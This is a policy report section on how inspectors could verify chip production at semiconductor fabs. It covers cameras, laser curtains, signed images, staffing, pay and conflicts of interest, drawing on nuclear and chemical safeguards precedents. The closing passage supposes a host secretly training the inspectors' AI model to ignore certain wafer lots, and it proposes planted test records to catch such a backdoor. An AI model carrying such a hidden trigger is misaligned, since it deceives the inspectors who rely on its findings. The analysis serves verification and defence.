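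The IAEA puts the availability of its cameras, unattended instruments and electronic seals at over 99.9%. It calculates this by comparing the number of failures with the number of times it used a system, so the figure doesn't show how long any one camera was not recording.

### A few doors or the whole floor?

A camera is most useful where everything of interest has to pass through a small space. The UN Special Commission, which dismantled Iraq's banned weapons in the 1990s, put remote-controlled cameras at the stands where Iraq tested missile engines, as Avellar and Grunewald describe. The commission therefore didn't need to film every workshop that could make missile parts.

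A fab has several such places.

| Camera position | What the pictures would settle | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Exits for finished wafers | How many boxes leave, and when | Which chips are in them |
| Links between buildings | Whether any carrier crossed | What it held |
| Wafer intake | How many boxes of blank wafers arrive | How many wafers become products |
| Photomask storage | When mask boxes arrive, leave or go to a scanner | Which design each mask holds |
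| Tool bays | Which tools are in use, and whether staff load them by hand | Whether a carrier is declared |
| Overhead tracks | Roughly how busy the fab is | Almost everything about a particular lot |

Uranium enrichment plants provide a precedent for watching the two ends of a process. Operators feed uranium gas into the plant from cylinders and collect it in other cylinders. A report by PNNL, a US government laboratory, concludes that cameras are better than seals at these two points because they can record every cylinder that passes, whether or not the operator declared it. Inspectors can then compare their own count with the operator's without filming the secret centrifuges in between.

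The same approach would greatly reduce the work in a fab. If each of the example fab's 4,800 carriers goes through 2,000 steps in 90 days, the carriers make about 107,000 stops a day. The undeclared run accounts for about 1,070 of these, and each looks like a normal delivery. Exit cameras would need to count only about 53 boxes a day.

Counting boxes could miss some wafers, since a fab could put 25 in a box and report 24. A scale under the exit camera would help. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so an extra one should show up if inspectors know what the empty box weighs. The scale could also trigger the camera.

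Exit cameras have to cover every way out, including those for waste, returned wafers and old equipment. A single chip fits in a pocket, unlike a whole wafer, but a fab that wanted to smuggle out loose chips would need a machine to cut up the wafers. Fabs don't normally have such a machine, so inspectors should treat one as a warning sign.

Cameras at the wafer intake would provide a useful cross-check, though a less precise one. Inspectors could calculate:

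Missing wafers = wafers in − wafers shipped − wafers scrapped − increase in stock

If the fab sent its 400 undeclared wafers a month out through an unwatched door, 4,800 would be missing after a year. But the fab has about 120,000 wafers inside, so a 1% error in counting them would be 1,200 wafers, equal to three months of the undeclared run. Fabs also buy many test wafers and reuse some of them, so inspectors would need several months of data before they could conclude much from a discrepancy.

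A camera at the door where masks enter the building would probably be more useful than one facing the mask shelves. A disguised design might need 70 new masks, so if 70 mask boxes arrive when the fab has not declared a new product, inspectors should ask why. The camera would not help if the fab declared a new phone processor and brought in masks for an AI chip under the phone processor's name.

The only tool bays worth filming are the minority where staff could most easily load an undeclared lot by hand to keep it out of the fab's software. Hand loading should be rare in a highly automated fab, though engineers on a development line would have innocent reasons for it.

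### Drawing a line with a laser

A laser curtain can monitor a boundary without taking pictures. *Laser Curtain For Containment And Tracking* describes one or more laser scanners fixed to structures such as walls and railings. The scanners continuously measure the distance to whatever is in front of them. When something crosses the boundary, the measurements change and the system records the time and place.

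Nuclear inspectors developed the laser curtain for stores of spent fuel, where they would otherwise have to seal every cask and return to check the seals. Seal checks expose people to radiation, and the number of casks keeps growing. According to the IAEA, laser curtains were in place at five facilities in four states by the end of 2024.

Inspectors can use the curtain together with cameras. *Laser Curtain for Containment (LCCT) advance technology* (Moreira, Bonino and colleagues, 2020) describes tests for a new fuel store at Argentina's Atucha I nuclear plant, where safeguards require two systems. The main one uses Next Generation cameras, and the researchers tested the curtain as part of the second. The combination makes sense because the laser still works when it is too dark for a camera.

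A curtain is easier to use in a fuel store than in a fab, because casks are supposed to stay still for years and any crossing deserves attention. A curtain across a busy loading dock would do little more than count crossings. In a fab, it would work best on a boundary that nothing should cross, such as an emergency exit, a hatch to the subfab or a disused bridge. It could also monitor the door of a room that the fab refuses to open while the two governments negotiate.

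A laser curtain would reveal less to a competitor than a camera would, because it records distances and times, not labels or screens. An infrared laser should not expose the photoresist, but the fab would want to check that the beam didn't interfere with the sensors on its tools and overhead vehicles.

The IAEA also uses lasers to find changes in a building. Its *Equipment Used in Safeguards* describes a scanner that makes a three-dimensional image of a room and compares it with an earlier one. This could save inspectors some of the 20 hours it would take to check 1,200 tools on foot. But fabs replace tools all the time, so the comparison would find many innocent changes. The scan would also be an extremely accurate map of the fab, so the fab would probably insist on keeping it on site.

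### Fitting cameras into a cleanroom

The yellow light in the lithography bays would spoil the colours in the pictures, but black and white is good enough for counting boxes.

Blocked views are a bigger problem. The IAEA's newer cameras have a 180-degree view, so one may replace four older ones, but tools would still block the view of whatever is behind them. If each camera could cover the fronts of two or three tools, a fab with 1,200 tools would need about 500 cameras.

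Any camera would need the same checks for dust, static and radio interference as other equipment before entering the cleanroom. It would also need repairs after installation. To repair a camera above a row of tools, a technician would have to work over the machines, and the fab might have to stop the vehicles on the overhead track. If the camera had tamper seals, an inspector would also have to be present during the repair.

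Cameras can fail or lose their view at times that suggest tampering. PNNL favours at least two at each position, so that one still works if the other breaks, is blocked or gets knocked. An agreement could also require the fab to report any gap within an hour and stop shipments through that exit until an inspector arrives. Without such a rule, a fab could deliberately block the lens with a tall cart and later claim it was an accident.

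The cameras could be kept off the fab's network by a separate cable to a sealed cabinet outside the cleanroom. If the cabinet sent pictures to the inspectorate, a device that only lets data out would stop anyone from using the connection to reach the cameras or the fab.

Putting the cameras at loading docks, gates and bridges would avoid most of these difficulties. Docks have ordinary lighting, cameras there are easier to reach with a ladder, and a little dust matters less because the wafers are already in closed boxes.

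### Keeping secrets out of the pictures

A long series of pictures could reveal which tools a fab buys, how it arranges them and which customers are getting more of its output. There are several ways to limit what the pictures reveal, but a cheating fab could exploit each of them.

| Remedy | What it protects | How a fab could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Blacking out part of the view | Screens, labels, new tools | Move carriers through the hidden part |
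| Low resolution | Text and fine details | Swap boxes that look alike |
| Storing pictures inside the fab | Everything until an inspector looks | Refuse to hand them over |
| Reviewing pictures only after an alarm | Ordinary production | Avoid setting off the alarm |

Low-resolution cameras are probably the best starting point, because inspectors usually need to see that a carrier moved, not read its label. If each pixel covers one centimetre, a carrier about 40 centimetres wide is about 40 pixels across and easy to recognise, while letters five millimetres high are smaller than a pixel. At the exits, where inspectors do need to identify each carrier, a separate reader could record its number.

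Blacking out part of a camera's view works well for things that don't move, such as a screen on a wall. A physical panel in front of the screen would be better than a software setting, because an inspector can see exactly what the panel covers and check that nobody has moved it.

**Storing pictures inside the fab** protects the fab most and the inspectors least. Iran, for example, began withholding recordings from IAEA cameras in 2021 and later had cameras removed. The agency then began reinstalling some under a new deal, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*. The reinstalled cameras could not show what had happened in the meantime.

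The sealed cabinet could partly solve this by sending out a digital fingerprint of each day's pictures, a short number that reveals nothing about the fab but no longer matches if anyone changes or deletes a picture. The fab could still refuse to show the pictures, but it couldn't edit them without being detected. The agreement could treat a refusal as denial of entry and require an immediate inspection.

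**Reviewing pictures only after an alarm** would leave most of them unseen and also save work. Inspectors would have to test the alarm, though, because if it never sounded, either nothing happened or the alarm didn't work. They could do this by checking a random 5% of the recordings. The undeclared run requires 16 boxes to leave each month. If the alarm missed them all and they left at different times, inspectors would have a 56% chance (1 − 0.95^16) of seeing at least one in the first month's sample.

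For most fabs, it would be reasonable to send low-resolution pictures of the exits straight to the inspectorate and keep any sharper pictures in the sealed cabinet. Pictures from inside the production hall would need much stronger protection, and inspectors would learn much less from them.

### Who would look at 43 million pictures a day?

If 500 cameras each take one picture a second, they produce 500 × 86,400 = 43.2 million pictures a day. A person looking at one picture a second for eight hours without a break would see 28,800. Viewing all 43.2 million would take 1,500 people, and their attention would soon lapse.

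Cameras at the narrow points would produce far less to review. Suppose that boxes, masks, waste and equipment cross the watched boundaries 200 times a day, and that two cameras each take ten pictures of every crossing. One person could look through the resulting 4,000 pictures in just over an hour.

Nuclear inspectors have spent years trying to reduce the work of reviewing camera footage. According to *Using deep machine learning to conduct object-based identification and motion detection*, older IAEA software could detect that a scene had changed, but inspectors still had to find the relevant events largely by eye, which was slow and led to mistakes. Motion detection also flags a passing cleaner as readily as a moving cask.

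Newer software learns to recognise particular objects. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes an IAEA system that identifies casks of spent fuel as they move from cooling ponds to dry storage at plants with CANDU reactors, a Canadian design. The system flags likely movements and fills in part of a report, and an inspector decides what the movements mean. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised this kind of review at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan.

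The European Union's nuclear inspectors use a tool that cuts the number of events they review manually by 98%, from 700 in six months to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The centre, which developed the tool, says it still spots everything that matters but doesn't give a miss rate. For a treaty, the miss rate would matter more than the 98%, because missing important events also reduces the number left to review.

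Published accuracy figures are hard to apply to cheating. In an early test, *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* reported a mean average precision of 92.9% for software trained on about 1,900 pictures and tested on 475. This score combines the share of objects the software finds with the share of its reports that are correct, so it doesn't mean the software misses 7.1% of objects. Random test pictures also can't show how well the software would work against someone trying to fool it.

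These tools would be much less useful on a fab floor than in a fuel store. Casks are large and rarely move. Carriers in the example fab make about 107,000 stops a day, so a 98% reduction would still leave more than 2,000 events a day. More importantly, the software couldn't pick out an undeclared carrier, because it looks the same as a declared one. Software that could match every carrier to the fab's records might do better, but it would need all those records and a clear view of every tag.

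The software also needs training at each site. In *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (2026), Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues train a separate model for each camera and area of interest because objects and activities vary widely between facilities. This would be manageable for ten exit cameras, but with 500 cameras in a hall where the tools keep changing, someone would be retraining models constantly.

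More general models may reduce that work. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues tried software for searching safeguards-style pictures with ordinary text prompts. During a training exercise, it processed pictures overnight and had results ready for the participants on the last day. Inspectors could use something similar to search a month of dock pictures for a type of box they had just learned about.

### Could a fab fake the pictures?

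AI can now generate convincing video, so inspectors can't trust footage just because it looks real. Avellar and Grunewald, writing about data centres, warn that someone could replace a live camera feed with a generated one that appears to show a compliant site.

Signing pictures inside the camera is a good defence against generated pictures. A forger couldn't produce a valid signature without the camera's key, and breaking into the camera to get the key should destroy it. If each signed picture also carries a time and a serial number, the fab can't pass off old pictures as new or remove some without being noticed.

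Signing is spreading to ordinary cameras. ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on*, a standard from the security-camera industry, gives different makers a common way to sign video. Viewers can still verify copied or exported clips. Avellar and Grunewald would prefer cameras built to IAEA standards but note that these aren't for sale. They suggest one commercial model with built-in certificates, though they could not confirm that it records time and location.

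A signature proves which camera took a picture, but not that the scene was real. A fab could put a high-quality screen in front of the lens, and the camera would sign whatever was on it. Avellar and Grunewald would place each camera within view of another, so that the second would record anyone tampering with the first. They also suggest adding a laser curtain, because the fab would then have to fool several independent systems at once. A laser measures distance, so it could detect a flat screen where there should be ten metres of loading dock.

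Inspectors could also fix a lamp in the camera's view and remotely make it blink in a random pattern. If the pictures don't show the right pattern at the right time, they aren't live. A forger with fast enough software might copy the blinking into a fake scene, so the lamp would supplement the seals and signatures.

None of this would expose a scene that the fab had staged. If workers loaded a box of good wafers labelled as scrap, every picture would be authentic. The men accused in the Super Micro case allegedly used physical replicas of servers, which would have looked just as convincing on signed video. Someone still has to open a few boxes and arrive at random times to check that the seals are intact and that the camera's view matches the room.

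### Inspecting by video call

A live video inspection could replace some trips. In what Avellar and Grunewald call an auditor-directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building and the auditor tells them where to go. The auditor can make a prepared video useless by asking the employee to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald rate both this and inspection through fixed cameras as medium in effectiveness, and a physical visit as high.

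A remote inspector could pick a random storage position in a fab and ask an employee to go there and read out the carrier's number. The inspector wouldn't need to gown or travel, and could give the fab only a few minutes' warning. Inspectors might make such calls every week between monthly visits.

But the employee controls the camera. They could walk slowly while a colleague swapped the carriers, or keep a telltale object out of view. The inspector would not know who else was in the room, so private interviews would be impossible. Video calls would be most useful for following up minor questions from the last visit, such as whether a broken tool is still out of service.

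Fabs already have security cameras, and some have robots that patrol the equipment and read gauges. None of the accounts of outside audits described earlier mentions an auditor using either; those audits relied on people going to the site. Intel's remote operations during the pandemic suggest that inspecting by camera would not be technically difficult. But a fab's own cameras are there to protect it from theft and accidents, and the fab controls the software, the storage and the view. An inspector could use them for convenience, but should not treat their footage as independent evidence.

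### Who should own the cameras?

An international inspectorate would probably find it easier to install cameras than a rival government would. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other.

The ratio may reflect what the treaties covered more than who did the inspecting. International agencies often monitor nuclear plants, which stay in one place for decades and suit fixed cameras, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union mostly counted missiles and launchers. The database also has only 99 mechanisms, so a few treaties could change the result considerably. The analysis came out of a two-day research event.

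Neutral ownership still has a practical advantage, because China would probably see an American camera in one of its fabs as a spying device, and the United States would probably see a Chinese one the same way. If a neutral body bought the cameras, held the keys and employed the reviewers, neither government would receive the raw pictures. Each could check a random sample of the cameras for hidden functions before installation.

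If the two governments would not accept a neutral body, they could share the cameras, much as the IAEA does with the 411 that belong to state or regional authorities. Both sides would get the same signed pictures and could check the signatures. The host would know exactly what the inspecting side had seen, and neither could produce an altered version in a dispute.

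## What expertise would inspectors need, and who could supply it?

An inspection team would need some members who understand how chips are made and others who know how to deal with a host who may be lying. An agreement would need few chip experts. Monthly visits to ten fabs would take about 30 inspectors, perhaps 18 of them chip specialists. Finding 18 people with the right skills would be easier than finding 18 whom rival governments and chipmakers would all let in.

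### Six kinds of expertise

| Expert | What they might notice | Where they could work |
|---|---|---|
| Process integration engineer | A "test lot" with a product's full wiring | Records room |
| Lithography and photomask specialist | A second mask set that is not a copy of the first | Records room, with trips to the mask store |
| Industrial engineer | Scanners busier than the declared lots can explain | Headquarters |
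| Fab software specialist | A record that someone created too late | Operations room |
| Safeguards professional | A replaced seal or a rehearsed answer | Floor, exits and interviews |
| Interpreter | A remark that the escort left out | Floor and interviews |

A process integration engineer makes the separate steps of production work together. If the fab's records described a lot as test wafers for one etcher, the engineer would know that those wafers had no reason to go through 14 layers of wiring. A software specialist might miss this, because the system allows the route, but might notice that someone created the lot's record two days after its wafers started moving.

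The mask specialist would judge whether a fab's explanations for its masks are plausible. For example, a busy fab may keep duplicate masks for a popular product, so a second set is not suspicious in itself. The specialist could say which layers a fab would normally duplicate and what to compare to confirm that the second set prints the same chip.

An industrial engineer would check whether the fab's total scanner passes match its declared output. Suppose every wafer in the example fab goes through an EUV scanner 20 times. The 39,600 declared wafers a month account for 792,000 passes, and the 400 undeclared ones add 8,000. But fabs sometimes strip off a badly printed layer and print it again, and a reprint rate of 1% would also add about 8,000 passes. The engineer would therefore need the reprint records before concluding that the extra passes came from undeclared wafers.

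None of these engineers would normally know how to question a hostile witness or preserve evidence. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, teaches both. In the year to July 2025 its courses included investigative interviewing, with role-playing exercises, and chain of custody, the record of who has held a piece of evidence at every moment. Another 18 inspectors took a course in diplomatic negotiation, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). An engineer who bagged a suspicious wafer without recording its chain of custody could make it worthless as proof.

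The inspection team should bring its own interpreter, because one supplied by the host could soften an answer or warn a witness. Existing inspectorates may lack the right languages. The OPCW job advertisement *Inspector (P-4) Rehire* lists Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish as useful second languages, but not Korean or Japanese.

Much of this work could happen outside the cleanroom. Inspectors checking random carriers need patience and the ability to notice when an escort is trying to mislead them, but they don't need a degree in chipmaking. The safeguards professional and the interpreter could therefore do these checks while three chip specialists worked through the records. The industrial engineer could cover all ten fabs from headquarters if the fabs agreed to send monthly totals, which would leave a travelling team of five.

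### How long training takes

According to the IAEA, new nuclear inspectors start with a three-month course on the law, the equipment and how to report results. The course ends with a practice inspection at a working nuclear power plant. The OPCW's course for chemical weapons inspectors took eight weeks in 2005 (OPCW, 2005) and had grown to 14 weeks by 2020 (OPCW, 2020).

These courses can be short because the trainees already know the industry. The IAEA asks for a science or engineering degree and nuclear experience, and one trainee had worked for Indonesia's atomic energy agency for 20 years. The OPCW also recruited by speciality. Its job advertisement *Inspector* (2017) sought analytical chemists and chemical production technologists. Even after the course, nuclear inspectors need more training and mentoring before they take responsibility for a site or a country, according to an IAEA job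 description.

Training an experienced fab engineer to inspect would be much quicker than teaching an inspector semiconductor engineering. A graduate might need two or three years in a fab before they could judge a process route. An experienced engineer could probably join an inspection team after four months of training and lead one after a year of visits. The first recruits would have no veteran fab inspectors to learn from, so they should practise at a willing fab where staff have hidden a few wafer carriers for them to find.

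Countries without advanced fabs could supply some of the staff. Since 1983 the IAEA has run a traineeship for young professionals, particularly those from states with little or no nuclear industry, according to its training page. The 2027 course will last about eight months (IAEA, 2026). That is too short to train a process engineer, but it could be enough to train someone to count boxes at an exit. Trainees from countries with no chip industry would also have fewer divided loyalties.

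Knowledge of chipmaking also goes out of date. Leading chipmakers introduce a new process generation every two or three years, and some of the changes could mislead an inspector who doesn't know about them. Intel's 18A process, which runs at Fab 52, puts the power wiring on the back of the wafer, so Intel bonds each wafer to a second one that supports it. An engineer who left the industry before this change might see a fab take in twice as many wafers as it ships and suspect a large undeclared production run.

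Inspectors' basic knowledge of chipmaking would stay useful longer than their knowledge of the details, and many fabs will run older processes for years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Fab inspection would need updating more often than chemical inspection but less often than inspection of AI. Hiring one or two people straight from a leading fab each year would probably keep a team current.

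### How many people ten fabs would need

The number of staff depends mostly on whether anyone has to be there at night.

| | Permanent posts | Monthly visits |
|---|---|---|
| Work at each fab | Three posts, day and night | Five people for five days |
| Total for ten fabs | 262,800 hours a year | 3,000 days a year |
| One person's working year | 1,700 hours | 210 days |
| Staff needed | About 155 | About 14 |

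A year has 8,760 hours, so one post filled around the clock takes 8,760 / 1,700, or just over five people. Ten fabs with three posts each need about 155 people. The visits take 12 × 5 × 5 = 300 working days at each fab. Neither total includes managers or the analysts who would study the results.

The figure of 14 is too low in practice, because inspectors would have to spend every working day of the year in a fab, with no time to travel, prepare or write reports. IAEA inspectors travel for up to 100 days a year. At that rate, the visits would need 30 people, in six teams of five making 20 visits each.

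Thirty inspectors would be a small organisation by arms control standards. IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is almost five times as many as the fab visits would take. But the 155 people needed for permanent posts would outnumber the OPCW's roughly 100 inspectors. If cameras at the exits meant each fab needed only one post instead of three, the number would fall to about 52.

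A five-day visit would also be much more likely to find the undeclared run in the example fab than the one-day visits assumed earlier. A pair of inspectors checking 110 carriers a day would check 550 in total. If they recognised one in five of the undeclared ones, they would have a 67% chance of finding the run, compared with 20% in a single day. But the fab would know about the inspection by the first evening, so the 67% figure holds only if people or equipment monitor the exits overnight.

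### Pay and the seven-year limit

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. They compare this with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI, and expect an AI inspectorate to struggle to recruit.

A fab inspectorate needs process engineers rather than AI developers, so that comparison is too pessimistic for fabs. An experienced process engineer in the United States probably earns between $120,000 and $250,000, and engineers elsewhere often earn less. International officials also usually pay no national income tax on their salaries. A pay gap remains for senior specialists, however. In *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*, the OPCW advertised its head of verification post at an estimated $15,952 a month, or about $191,000 a year. A senior lithography specialist might have to take a pay cut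 even to lead the whole division.

Closing the pay gap would be cheap. Paying 18 chip specialists an extra $150,000 each would cost $2.7 million a year, which by Intel's lowest estimate is about what a fab loses when it drops two carriers of wafers. The obstacle is more likely to be an international organisation's pay scale, which may not allow an engineer to earn twice as much as the team leader.

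The inspectorate would also have no public-sector pool to recruit from. The IAEA has hired nuclear inspectors from Mexico's nuclear safety commission, Indonesia's atomic agency and British Nuclear Fuels, but few governments employ anyone who has run an advanced fab. Even the US government, which helped to create the semiconductor industry, was buying only a very small part of its output by 2017 (NDIA, *Trusted Microelectronics Joint Working Group Team 4 White Paper*, 2017). The inspectorate would have to hire from companies that often complain of a shortage of engineers.

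The inspectorate would then have to keep the people it hired. The OPCW normally limits professional staff to seven years to stop work there from becoming a lifelong career. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the limit for a loss of expertise, and the OPCW's director-general reported in 2025 that the limit makes it hard to maintain the right balance of technical specialities.

Member states have been loosening the rule. In 2023 they allowed one-year extensions, up to three years in total (OPCW, 2023). In March 2025 they agreed that up to 20 former staff at a time could return for one more seven-year term, normally after three years away, and decided to review the arrangement in 2027 (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW had already been rehiring former inspectors under a separate decision, and the director-general credited this with noticeably improving its work.

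Such a tenure limit would hurt a fab inspectorate more because it would have so few inspectors. With 30 inspectors, it would have about six lithography specialists, and it would lose a third of them if two reached the limit in the same year. The limit does bring in people with recent knowledge, but rotating inspectors between fabs would keep them from getting too close to their hosts without losing their experience.

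### Conflicts of interest

Almost everyone who could judge a process route has worked for a chipmaker or a toolmaker. Some will hold shares in a former employer, and many will hope to return to the industry. An inspector might go easy on a fab that could offer them a job, or be too hard on a former employer's rival.

It is easy to require inspectors to sell their shares and declare past jobs, but harder to decide which fabs each person may inspect. The settlement between TSMC and SMIC required that consultants who helped with audits have no past ties to SMIC. A treaty could copy that rule, but it couldn't also exclude people who had worked for a competitor, because only a handful of companies make advanced chips and they all compete. Engineers who used to work for toolmakers may be the best compromise. They have often worked in several companies' fabs, although each may know only one kind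 of machine well.

Inspectors' expertise makes the secrecy problem worse. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about inspectors in data centres, because someone who walks through one sees little beyond the layout and the hardware they came to check. In a fab, the choice and arrangement of tools can be a trade secret, and a process engineer from a rival company might learn a lot from seeing them that an interpreter would miss. This is another reason to send the safeguards pair onto the floor and keep the engineers in the records room, where the fab can remove customers' names and hold on to the engineers' notes.

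The engineers would still remember what they read. Harack and colleagues point out that a person's memory can't be wiped like a computer's. They suggest barring people who examine very sensitive AI code or data from working for any state or major AI company for some years. At the extreme, these people might live and work in isolation for years, but Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most cases.

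Banning specialists from chip jobs after they leave would deter recruits unless the inspectorate paid them during the ban. If the 18 specialists stayed for seven years on average, two or three would leave each year. With a two-year ban, about five people would be on paid leave at any time, which is affordable. A ban would be less of a burden for engineers close to retirement, but their knowledge would go out of date sooner.

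Harack and colleagues also suggest limiting what such a person can report. An assessor would study the secret material in a controlled place and send out only a yes or no for each question. A process engineer could answer "Does this route fit the declared product?" without revealing any of its steps. But a bare "no" would be a weak basis for accusing the United States or China of breaking a treaty, so the agreement would need a second stage, in which an engineer chosen by each side looked at the same route.

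National laws may rule out some of the best candidates. Since October 2022, US citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help certain Chinese fabs make advanced chips. Taiwan requires some people who have worked on state-funded key technologies to ask permission before travelling to mainland China. These rules are meant to stop engineers from helping Chinese chipmakers, but a cautious lawyer might still advise an engineer not to join an inspection. The agreement should explicitly exempt inspectors from these rules.

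Host governments can also object to individual inspectors. Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors, and the agency's board called on it to reverse the decision (IAEA, 2025). A state could weaken an inspection without refusing it, for example by rejecting the only two mask specialists who speak its language. An agreement could allow each state a few rejections a year and require it to accept a replacement with the same skill before the next visit.

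### Who should employ them?

Past treaties suggest that who supplies the inspectors depends on how many countries join. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that treaties between two states used inspectors from the other state 95% of the time and an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. They argue that two countries can manage mutual inspections but that hundreds of pairings would be very hard to coordinate, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

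The coordination argument is weaker for chips because only a few countries have advanced fabs. The 47.4% figure also means that treaties with many members used other arrangements more than half the time. The neutrality argument is stronger.

**Rival states** could supply inspectors soonest. Each government would trust its own people and could pay them what it liked. But a chipmaker would see a rival government's process engineer as a potential spy, and the accused government would dismiss any finding as politically motivated. Many leading fabs are in Taiwan and South Korea, which might not want to be inspected only by Americans and Chinese.

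Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend **a new international body**. It would take longer to build, and governments can neglect even an established one. By May 2025, 28 years after the chemical weapons treaty took effect, 51 member states had still not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, and only 75% had met its visa requirements, promised to meet them, or needed no visa. An international body is also subject to political disputes. China has complained of "a growing tendency toward politicization and division" at the OPCW, according to Xinhua's *China calls for multilateralism in ban on chemical weapons* (2025).

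An international body could check national regulators and leave the inspections to them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that certifies countries rather than companies. This would need far fewer chip experts. It suits an agreement whose members mainly worry about careless companies, but not one whose members suspect each other, because each regulator would work for a government under suspicion.

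**An accredited third party** could be a private laboratory or inspection company. Ilhan and colleagues, who favour such verifiers, would apply the strictest checks to the chips where an attack would do most harm. A fab inspectorate could likewise save its scarce engineers for fabs that can make AI processors. Suitable companies already exist, such as SGS, which sells testing, inspection and certification to chip plants. But SGS's *Semiconductor Services* also offers to help those plants reduce risk and keep running, and a company that earns most of its money from chipmakers has a reason not to upset them. Its home government could also put pressure on it.

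A mix of permanent staff and borrowed engineers would probably work best. An international body could employ the team leaders, safeguards staff and software specialists, who would see the most sensitive evidence and need to stay for years. It could borrow process and mask engineers from accredited companies for a few visits at a time, and pay the companies market rates itself. The United States and China could each send an observer if they didn't trust the result, though the fab would then have more people to worry about.

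### How much could AI do for a small team?

AI systems could do much of the reading. Three specialists cannot study the histories of 4,800 carriers in five days, but software can compare each one with the carrier's declared route, check floor plans against earlier versions and translate documents.

Suppose an AI system flags 80% of the undeclared carriers in the example fab and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 86 carriers, 38 of them undeclared. If each took 15 minutes to open and examine, one pair could check them all in just over three days. At the same pace, 300 carriers chosen at random would take 11 days and include about three undeclared ones.

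The 80% figure is invented, and it depends on the fab making mistakes. AI can find a wafer lot whose recorded history is inconsistent, but not one whose records the fab has edited well. Inspectors would therefore have to keep choosing some carriers at random.

Reading images of the circuits themselves is harder. Models that trace the patterns in electron microscope pictures can fail when the process generation, the manufacturer or the microscope settings change, according to *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026). More training pictures would help, but chipmakers don't want to share them. The paper proposes generating artificial pictures from a few real ones, keeping their look but heavily distorting the design.

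Another approach is to let each company train a shared model on its own premises and send out only the changes to the model. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) found that this improved results, but the researchers could still reconstruct sensitive data from those changes. A chipmaker that helped train the inspectors' AI might therefore reveal part of a design.

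Both sides would have to trust the system. The host would fear that the system was copying its secrets, and the inspectors would fear that the host had trained it to overlook certain lots. Harack and colleagues propose that both sides check the hardware and code, and run the most sensitive analysis in a jointly controlled data centre in a neutral country. They admit that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

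A fab inspection might need only one sealed computer, which would stay in the building and have its memory erased after each visit. Ansari argues that equipment for verifying AI agreements doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. That standard would suit the computer's case and electronics better than the AI model inside, because an altered seal is visible, while a model that someone has trained to ignore wafer lots with a certain code can look normal.

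The two sides could test for this by planting false records. If each secretly added 50 imaginary undeclared lots to a copy of the fab's data and the system found all 100, they could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 3% of lots like those. They would learn little about a method of cheating that neither side had thought to plant.
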